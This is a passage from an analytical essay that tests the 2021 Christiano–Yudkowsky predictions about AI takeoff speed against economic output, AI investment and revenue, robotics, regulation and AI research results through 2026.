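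When they returned to the subject a week later, Christiano still disliked that Yudkowsky could not win until the end. They settled nothing, but they did name some other signs. In the log of Christiano and colleagues, Yudkowsky said that a Tesla factory designed to copy itself, including its mines, chips and solar panels, would clearly show that they were in Christiano's world. Spending of more than $50 billion on a single AGI project would be weak evidence of the same. At $10 trillion, he thought the evidence might favour Christiano by about 20 to 1. Christiano did not expect AI to be able to do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 without human help until after output had doubled in four years.

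Shulman suggested that a huge, sudden improvement in automated programming or competition mathematics could provide evidence for Yudkowsky's view before any AI catastrophe, if it came from one discovery rather than from larger inputs. Yudkowsky agreed that this was much more likely on his view, but he would not predict it for the next three years.

### Other things to measure

AI revenue should rise well before total output does, because AI starts as a small part of the economy. Suppose AI revenue is 0.1% of world output, or roughly $100 billion, and triples every year. AI would then take a little over three years to raise world growth to 9%, and more than six to produce the first one-year doubling. Regulation can keep revenue down in closed sectors, but not in software, where companies don't need permission to sell.

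Revenue can also fall far short of the value that AI creates. Yudkowsky pointed out that if several companies sell similar coding tools, competition may keep their earnings low even if the tools become very good. SemiAnalysis' *AI Dark Output* describes anecdotal signs that customers spend much of their AI budget on work nobody previously paid for. National accounts record at most what the customer paid for the AI. A developer that uses its own AI for research may record no sale, and that is the use most likely to come just before a takeoff.

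Korinek and McKelvey (2026) propose adjusting AI production for quality, and use this to derive a figure for "AI GDP". The adjustment matters when prices fall quickly. If AI revenue doubles in a year while the price of work of a given quality falls by 90%, production has risen twentyfold. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI?* (2026) compares this with computer chips, whose share of GDP stayed modest for decades while their quality-adjusted output grew enormously. It also objects that such adjustments measure how much a product improves, not how much the improvements are worth to buyers. This is less of a fault in a warning measure than in GDP, because an AI ability can be dangerous even if few customers want it.

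The "alien accountants" Christiano imagines would notice a takeoff long before it appeared in GDP, because they count future returns. The stock market is the closest thing to this that people can observe. Kokotajlo also considers AI companies' share prices a significantly better measure than world GDP, though not a great one. Regulation would hide AI's potential from investors only if they expected the rules to last.

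But investors have to foresee the change. Yudkowsky complained in the September 2021 conversations that markets had been slow to react to Covid, and that he had read about the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande weeks before share prices fell sharply. Investors can also be too optimistic, and a bubble would look like a takeoff until it burst. An investor who expects AI to kill everybody has no reason to pay more for shares, because nobody would be alive to collect the profits.

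Tom Davidson's measure, the time from AI that could do 20% of human work to AI that could do all of it, doesn't depend on market adoption. Scott Alexander explains on Astral Codex Ten that "could" means the AI is clever enough in principle, even if no firm has adapted it to the job or connected it to a robot. A law against using AI in hospitals therefore wouldn't affect the measure. But the starting point is hard to identify. Writing in 2023, Alexander was not sure that AI couldn't already do 20% of jobs, and the measure gives little warning if nobody can tell when the period began. An AI might also become dangerous through a narrow skill, such as persuasion, when it could still do only a small part of human work.

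The speed-up of AI research is closer to the cause of a takeoff than GDP is. It compares how fast AI improves with AI's help to how fast it would improve without that help. Yudkowsky doubted in 2021 that anybody could measure AI progress, and asked "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?" Christiano suggested tracking how quickly the computing power needed for a given task falls, or how much better the results get for a fixed budget. The computing power needed for one standard image-recognition test had been halving in a little over a year. Christiano also wanted to count only the gain in the whole field's output, after accounting for the delays that people cause. An AI that wrote papers twice as fast would not count as doubling progress if experiments took as long as before.

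Forecasters now use this measure. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, based their shortened forecasts largely on METR's estimate for Anthropic. Regulation can hardly hide it, because a company needs no licence to let AI write its code or run its experiments. But a company can keep it secret by denying outsiders access to its research.

| Measure | When it would move | Can regulation hide it? | What else could mislead |
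|---|---|---|---|
| World output | last, after wide use | yes, if enough sectors are closed | the J-curve, recoveries from slumps |
| AI revenue | years before output, if it grows steadily | partly | competition, use inside AI companies |
| Quality-adjusted AI production (Korinek and McKelvey) | before revenue, if prices are falling | partly | abilities that buyers do not value |
| Market value of AI companies | when investors foresee profits | only if they expect the rules to last | bubbles, late reactions |
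| Time from 20% to 100% of tasks | the start comes before wide use, but the length is known only at the end | no | an unclear starting point, dangerous narrow skills |
| Speed-up of AI research | probably before AI can do most other work | hardly | secrecy, disputes over how to measure progress |

Kokotajlo's scenario, in which the government requisitions computing centres, is a hard test for all of these measures. The government's AGI would earn no revenue, and investors might sell shares in AI companies that had just lost their computers. Davidson's measure and the research speed-up could still reveal the danger, but only to people the government allowed to examine the system.

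## The predictions of 2021 against the record to 2026

During the September 2021 conversations, Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano predict where AI would go over the next three years, and that somebody check their predictions later. Under his scoring rule, a prediction that both accepted would count for neither. They never drew up a full list, and Yudkowsky said he didn't think he knew numbers, but the logs contain enough signs of what they expected to compare with what has happened since.

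| Sign discussed in 2021 | Whose view it favours | Record by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| World output stays near its trend | Yudkowsky, weakly | yes |
| AI pushes world growth to 10% in a year | Christiano | no |
| Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI | Christiano | yes |
| They spend trillions a year | Christiano | not yet |
| One AGI project costs more than $50 billion | Christiano, weakly | planned, and probably under way |
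| Revenue from coding models grows smoothly | Christiano | it grew faster and less smoothly than he guessed |
| Robots drive most vehicles and halve warehouse labour | Christiano | no |
| The AI industry grows slowly | Yudkowsky | no |
| AI looks very able but adds little value | Yudkowsky | partly |
| AI does the machine-learning experiments of 2020 unaided before output doubles in four years | Yudkowsky | largely yes |

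Most of these signs had no predicted date. Christiano expected his to appear before the end of a takeoff, so a "no" in the table may only mean that the sign is still to come.

### World output

World output fell by about 3% in 2020 and grew by more than 6% in 2021, the kind of rebound that Yudkowsky wanted to exclude from their bet. It then grew by roughly 3.5% a year in 2022 and 2023, and by 3.3% in 2024, according to the International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook, October 2025* (2025). The fund's latest figures are 3.5% for 2025, 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027 (Kurtenbach, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*, 2026). Annual growth averaged 3.7% from 2000 to 2019 (NCB Capital Markets, *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth*).

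On these figures, world output will have grown by about 14% over the four years to the end of 2026. Christiano's test requires 100%.

Global growth has held steady because strong AI investment has offset the damage from war in the Middle East, which has kept oil above $100 a barrel (Lawder, *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, 2026). The IMF doesn't expect AI to break the trend soon. Even in its scenario where AI investment brings unusually large and early productivity gains, world output in 2029 is only 0.6% higher than in its main forecast (中国证券报, *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性*, 2026). That is about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year.

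Yudkowsky was right that output would stay on trend, but Christiano's view implied much the same for these years. If worldwide AI revenue rose from $100 billion to $300 billion in one year, the increase would add about 0.2% to an economy of well over $100 trillion. By Yudkowsky's own scoring rule, normal growth up to 2026 is almost no evidence for his view over Christiano's.

Productivity might be expected to rise first in the United States, where companies have invested most heavily in AI. Output per hour in American business was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to revised figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), slightly above the first estimate in its *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. Growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% over the previous twelve years but close to the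 2.2% average since 1947.

AI probably explains little of the recent pickup in productivity. Four economists at the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, reviewed the evidence up to about June 2026 in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026). They conclude that AI's effect on total productivity still looks small, and that the pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. They wrote too early to consider the third quarter, when productivity grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. Single quarters are very noisy, so this may or may not be the start of a lasting rise.

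### Investment in AI

Christiano's spending forecasts have done much better. In his logged discussion with Yudkowsky, he estimated that about $10 billion a year went to AI research and about $100 billion to computer hardware research. He was betting on spending of something more like trillions, financed by huge speculative rises in AI companies' valuations, and thought revenue would probably be in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" under his own model.

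In 2026 Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (Fortune, October 2026). Together the four plan to spend about $740 billion, up from about $410 billion in 2025. Some of it pays for warehouses and ordinary computing, but AI accounts for most of the increase. If the total grew by another 80% in 2027, it would exceed a trillion dollars.

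Christiano also predicted that chip-making would expand so fast that companies would bid up the price of its inputs "crazily". Memory chips and other parts for data centres have become much more expensive, and Carollo and colleagues find that AI-related price rises have raised overall American inflation. Share prices have also moved as he predicted. Furman (2026) calculates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that seven companies involved in building AI infrastructure account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022.

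But he was wrong about who would profit. He expected Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, to lose its large markup and do worse than other companies exposed to AI, and he offered to compare it with the chip manufacturer TSMC. By late 2025, Nvidia's share price was about eight times its level at the time of the debate, while TSMC's was about two and a half times. This forecast has little bearing on takeoff speed, but it is one of the few in the log that anyone can check against a price.

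The $50 billion sign is harder to judge, because it depends on what counts as one project. OpenAI and its partners announced in January 2025 that they would spend $500 billion over four years on data centres for OpenAI. A tenth of that would reach Yudkowsky's mark. He had also said he would start to be surprised if AGI attracted more investment than a TSMC factory, and a leading chip factory costs around $20 billion.

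Nobody has come close to spending $100 billion to train one model, the larger figure that Christiano mentioned for Google. According to Carollo and colleagues, training a leading model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips. Fifty thousand chips at $40,000 each would cost $2 billion, and the developer can reuse them for the next model. Most of the money goes into serving customers and running many smaller experiments. Present sums are also well below the $10 trillion that Yudkowsky thought would strongly favour Christiano's view.

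The pace matters as well as the total. Christiano said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in total to spending $1 trillion in a single year. An industry growing by 80% a year is expanding very fast, but not in jumps that large.

### How much of American growth comes from AI

Estimates of AI's contribution to American growth differ greatly. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) reports that AI could be driving about a third of it. EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026) reports an estimate of 1.3 points by Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo. That would be more than half of the 2.3% growth that the IMF expects for 2026.

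Much of the disagreement seems to come from imports. When an American company buys a $100 server made in Taiwan, American investment and imports both rise by $100. Statisticians subtract imports from GDP, so American output doesn't change. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter of 2026, AI-related investment added about as much to GDP growth as AI-related imports subtracted.

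Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened without the data-centre boom. Spending on data centres and their equipment is now about 2.5% of GDP, or $840 billion a year. By the third quarter of 2026, this spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and he assumes that three-quarters of the extra is imported. The boom has therefore raised American output by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including extra spending by people whose shares have risen. These are total effects since mid-2024, not annual ones.

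Imports cancel out for the world as a whole, because each country's imports are another country's exports. Furman's figure therefore understates the effect on world output, the measure Christiano's definition uses. The extra American spending is roughly $430 billion a year, or about 0.4% of world output. It took more than two years to build up, so it added less than 0.2 percentage points a year to world growth.

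Even that is probably too high, because the boom has displaced other investment. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) finds that data centres have pushed interest rates up, while weaker housing investment has pulled them down. American private investment outside data centres and computing equipment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Factory construction is down 22% in a year and warehouse construction 13%. Christiano partly expected this, as he thought steel production might fall during the boom because manufacturers would switch capacity to making computers.

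All these figures measure what companies spend to build AI. The gains from using it are separate and so far smaller. Furman thinks a small increase in productivity is beginning to appear, but says it is hard to see.

### Revenue and coding models

AI developers' revenue has grown much faster than their investment. OpenAI said in January 2026 that its annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) was $2 billion in 2023, $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025. Anthropic reported $14 billion in February 2026 and said the figure had grown more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. Their combined figure rose fourfold, from about $7 billion at the end of 2024 to nearly $30 billion a year later. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's growth had since stagnated.

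This growth is much faster than the slow growth that Christiano said would favour Yudkowsky. But it also exceeds the threshold of about threefold a year, above which a takeoff counts as fast in the simple model of AI and human output. If AI revenue kept quadrupling until it rivalled the rest of the economy, Christiano would be right that AI becomes very valuable before it transforms the world, but the takeoff might still count as fast by his own definition.

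He made a more specific forecast about Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, guessing that its revenue would quickly reach a level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Five doublings from $10 million would give $320 million by 2026. By February 2026, Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, alone was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, less than a year after it went on general sale. Revenue at Cursor, a code editor built on AI models, grew from $100 million a year to $1 billion between January and November 2025.

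Yudkowsky had suggested that Christiano should win if income from coding models followed a smooth exponential, and that he should win if it looked "jumpier". They never agreed on how to measure this. OpenAI's total revenue has roughly tripled each year, which looks like Christiano's smooth exponential. Revenue from individual coding products looks jumpier, since several went from nothing to hundreds of millions of dollars within a year or so. Yudkowsky had also named Codex as a likely place for such a jump.

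Still, the jumps don't fit his rule that extra cleverness brings economic gains only when it can get around the bureaucracy. The coding products became more useful and programmers bought them, although the products didn't get around any bureaucracy.

### Christiano's argument from revenue

In 2023 Christiano argued that AI revenue had already provided evidence about takeoff speed. People who expect a slow takeoff think AI will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. People who expect a fast takeoff think it will earn less by then, but they usually don't say how much less. Christiano assumed that they would assign an equal probability, one-sixth, to each of the six tenfold ranges between $10 million and $10 trillion.

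He guessed that large general-purpose models would earn about $1 billion in 2023. By then AI had passed two of the six powers of ten without an explosion, which used up a third of the fast view's probability. The slow view had expected to pass them all along. The evidence therefore favoured slow takeoff by 3 to 2. For annual revenue of *R* dollars, the factor is

6/(13 − log₁₀ *R*)

It rises to about 2.4 at $30 billion, 3 at $100 billion and 6 at $1 trillion. Christiano expected revenue to reach $10 billion within two or three years, if not sooner, and it did.

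One critic replied that Christiano had no right to invent this prediction for other people. A theory about how AGI will take off might imply nothing about how much money other software makes first, just as the law of conservation of energy doesn't predict how fast a radioactive substance decays, which isn't a flaw in the law. The critic added that tourists were already using poor machine translation in the 1990s, and that translation is an industry of about $60 billion a year. In the critic's view, it was therefore always obvious that AI short of AGI could earn $1 billion, so reaching that level was no evidence.

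Christiano answered that anyone who expects a fast takeoff must believe that weaker AI won't transform the world first. He said they could put the limit anywhere, but should explain why AI could earn $1 trillion and not $10 trillion. He seems right, but the critic is also right that the early steps are weaker evidence than the formula implies, because almost everyone expected AI to pass them. Most of the evidence would come between $1 trillion and $100 trillion, and AI hasn't reached that range.

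Christiano accepted one defense of the fast view, that if AGI arrives soon, other AI will have no time to earn trillions, whatever its potential. His probability of a fast takeoff has risen since 2018, so he evidently considered more than revenue.

A more basic objection is that takeoff in Christiano's sense hasn't begun. World output has not doubled in four years or in one, and AI has had no clear effect on its growth. On this view, there has been little chance yet to see whether takeoff is slow, and people who say the record has settled the question confuse the speed of AI progress with the speed of takeoff.

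Some people reply that takeoff has begun, but unevenly. Current systems beat most people at programming and mathematics and are already speeding up work in both, although they aren't AGI. That may be a reasonable use of the word "takeoff", but it doesn't support Christiano's prediction. He expected incredibly powerful AI to emerge in a world that was already visibly transformed, and the world of 2026 isn't. Anyone who thinks takeoff is well under way, or that superintelligence is a year off, has to conclude that it looks like the kind he called fast. For people who expect another ten or fifteen years, the objection is correct and the prediction hasn't been tested yet.

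### Robots, warehouses and factories

Christiano was too optimistic about physical work. In the log of Christiano and colleagues, he expected robot cars and trucks "driving everywhere", and he expected warehouse labour to halve again and human work in manufacturing perhaps to halve too. He also expected AI to replace most of the brokers who negotiate shipping and most work in finance and loan origination. He didn't think manufacturing robots would add much to GDP. These predictions were for the years before "the crazy stuff", with no particular date attached.

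Little of this is visible in the figures. In American manufacturing, output per hour has risen only 0.3% a year since late 2019, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and it fell slightly over the past year. Hours worked have fallen 0.2% a year, a rate at which they would take more than three centuries to halve.

Warehouses have changed more. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had installed its millionth robot, about three times as many as in 2021. Its workforce stayed at roughly 1.5 million people. Amazon now handles more parcels, so each one needs less labour, but the labour per parcel probably hasn't halved.

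These results favour Yudkowsky's expectation that physical work would change slowly, but not his explanation. As Shulman pointed out, companies are already allowed to automate factories and warehouses. Robots are still too clumsy or expensive for most of the remaining tasks.

### Law, cost or capability

If regulation were the main thing keeping AI out of GDP, AI would spread quickly wherever people are free to use it and slowly wherever they need permission. The table compares six uses of AI.

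| Use | Permission needed | State in 2025–26 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | none | rapid growth | capability, and time to reorganise |
| Hotels and restaurants | little | hardly any use | capability and cost |
| Manufacturing | little | flat productivity | capability and cost |
| Driverless taxis | state or city approval | growing from a small base | capability and cost, with law in some places |
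| New drugs | national approval after trials | first late-stage trial | trials |
| Data centres and power | local permits, grid connection | very rapid growth | equipment and grid, with some law |

The first three rows cover work that needs little permission, yet their results differ widely. In August 2025 about 10% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The share was about a quarter in the information industry, and about a tenth as large in hotels and restaurants. Restaurants need no licence to use AI, but a language model can't do physical work such as serving food. Across the economy, Carollo and colleagues find that adoption is growing fast but that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. For most of these firms, the reason can't be that using AI is illegal.

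Yudkowsky gave driverless cars as an example of late approval, though he also said in 2021 that ten years would be enough for approval in many countries. Approval took less time than that in several American cities. Waymo now gives more than half a million driverless rides a week, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). Waymo found that over 270 million miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

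On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after several Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The ban enforced a limit that the technology already had, so it supports Yudkowsky less than it appears to, even though a regulator stopped a service with a good safety record. Waymo then paused freeway rides across the country, including in states that had not asked it to, but its cars kept operating on city streets.

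Law matters more in New York, where state rules still kept out taxis without a human driver as of early 2026. But Arizona and Texas have been far more welcoming for years, and people still drive nearly all the cars there. Chinese cities have also allowed large driverless services, which is evidence against Yudkowsky's claim that regulators everywhere make the same mistakes. Waymo's service is also still small. At about $20 a ride, its half a million rides a week would bring in roughly half a billion dollars a year, compared with the $10 billion that Yudkowsky thought existing technology could earn in cities built around it.

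**New drugs** fit his argument best. In September 2026, Insilico Medicine announced that it had dosed the first patient in what it calls the first late-stage trial of a drug from generative AI. The drug, rentosertib, treats lung scarring. The company took about 18 months to find a biological target and choose a molecule, and first gave the drug to people around the end of 2021. The lead investigator expects approval in another three or four years, which would bring testing to about eight years. Cutting the initial 18 months to a day would have shortened the whole process by less than a fifth.

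The law requires those trials, but about nine in ten drugs that enter human testing fail, and no AI can yet reliably tell which ones will. Better AI could remove part of the delay by predicting failures earlier, without any change in regulation.

Data centres need permits and a lot of electricity, so they are the best test of whether regulation can stop the industries that Christiano cared about. Regulation has caused delays. By March 2025, the research group Data Center Watch had counted $64 billion of American projects that local opposition had blocked or delayed. Power plants that began operating in 2023 had typically waited about five years after asking to join the grid, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

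Companies have mostly found ways round this. In 2024 Elon Musk's xAI got its first data centre in Memphis running in 122 days, partly by bringing in gas turbines before it had air permits for them. Other companies have moved to places with spare power. Spending by the four largest companies still rose by about 80% in 2026, while American construction of power facilities rose by only 6%. Electricity may become a tighter limit as the industry grows, and then permits for power lines will matter more. As Shulman expected, the industry with the most money at stake has so far been the hardest to hold back.

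### Mathematics and machine-learning research

AI's recent research results contrast oddly with world output growth of 3.1%. Carollo and colleagues cite the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars, as an example of AI speeding up research. By November 2026 mathematicians had also used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

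Yudkowsky came out slightly ahead on mathematics. In late 2021 he gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano settled on about 8%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025, though they did not solve the hardest problem. The result is evidence for Yudkowsky by a factor of about two. He had also predicted that AI would take less and less time to go from barely managing a task to beating the best humans at it. Progress in mathematics fits this prediction very well, since the language models of 2021 failed most school competition problems. Christiano had correctly expected such progress to take years rather than decades.

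Christiano said that AI that "looks really smart" but adds little value would count against him. Yudkowsky can point to a system that solves famous problems but has had little visible effect on the economy. Christiano can answer that the AI industry's revenue is multiplying every year, which shows that customers find value in it, and that mathematics is a poor test. Employing the world's mathematicians costs far less than 0.1% of world output, so replacing all of them would barely change GDP. Proofs are also unusually easy to check, so an AI can train on millions of attempts that a computer marks right or wrong, which isn't possible for work such as planning a hospital's staffing.

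Laws don't prevent firms from using a model that excels at mathematics, but many firms don't know what to do with one or can't rely on it for the less well-defined parts of their work. Some may be on the early part of the J-curve. This supports Yudkowsky's forecast of flat output, but the main causes are AI's limits and slow adoption, and regulation is a minor one.

The automation of AI research is a more serious problem for Christiano. He expected a four-year doubling of output before AI could do the machine-learning experiments of 2020 unaided. He didn't specify which experiments, but AI agents can now write the code for a small training run, start it, read the results and decide what to try next, which is what many researchers in the field spent their days doing in 2020. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic is further evidence against his prediction. He also said that giant projects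 in which a company automates itself without large effects outside the company would be a sign that Yudkowsky was right. Those outside effects are no longer small for the software industry or for makers of memory chips, but they are small for the world economy.

This failed prediction is more informative than five years of normal growth figures because it concerns the order of events. Christiano expected AI to transform production before it could do much of its own research. Instead, AI research is being automated first, in a business that needs no permits, while factories have barely changed. Whether the rest of the economy can still double first now depends mostly on how long AI takes to go from helping with research to doing all of it, which regulators have little influence over.
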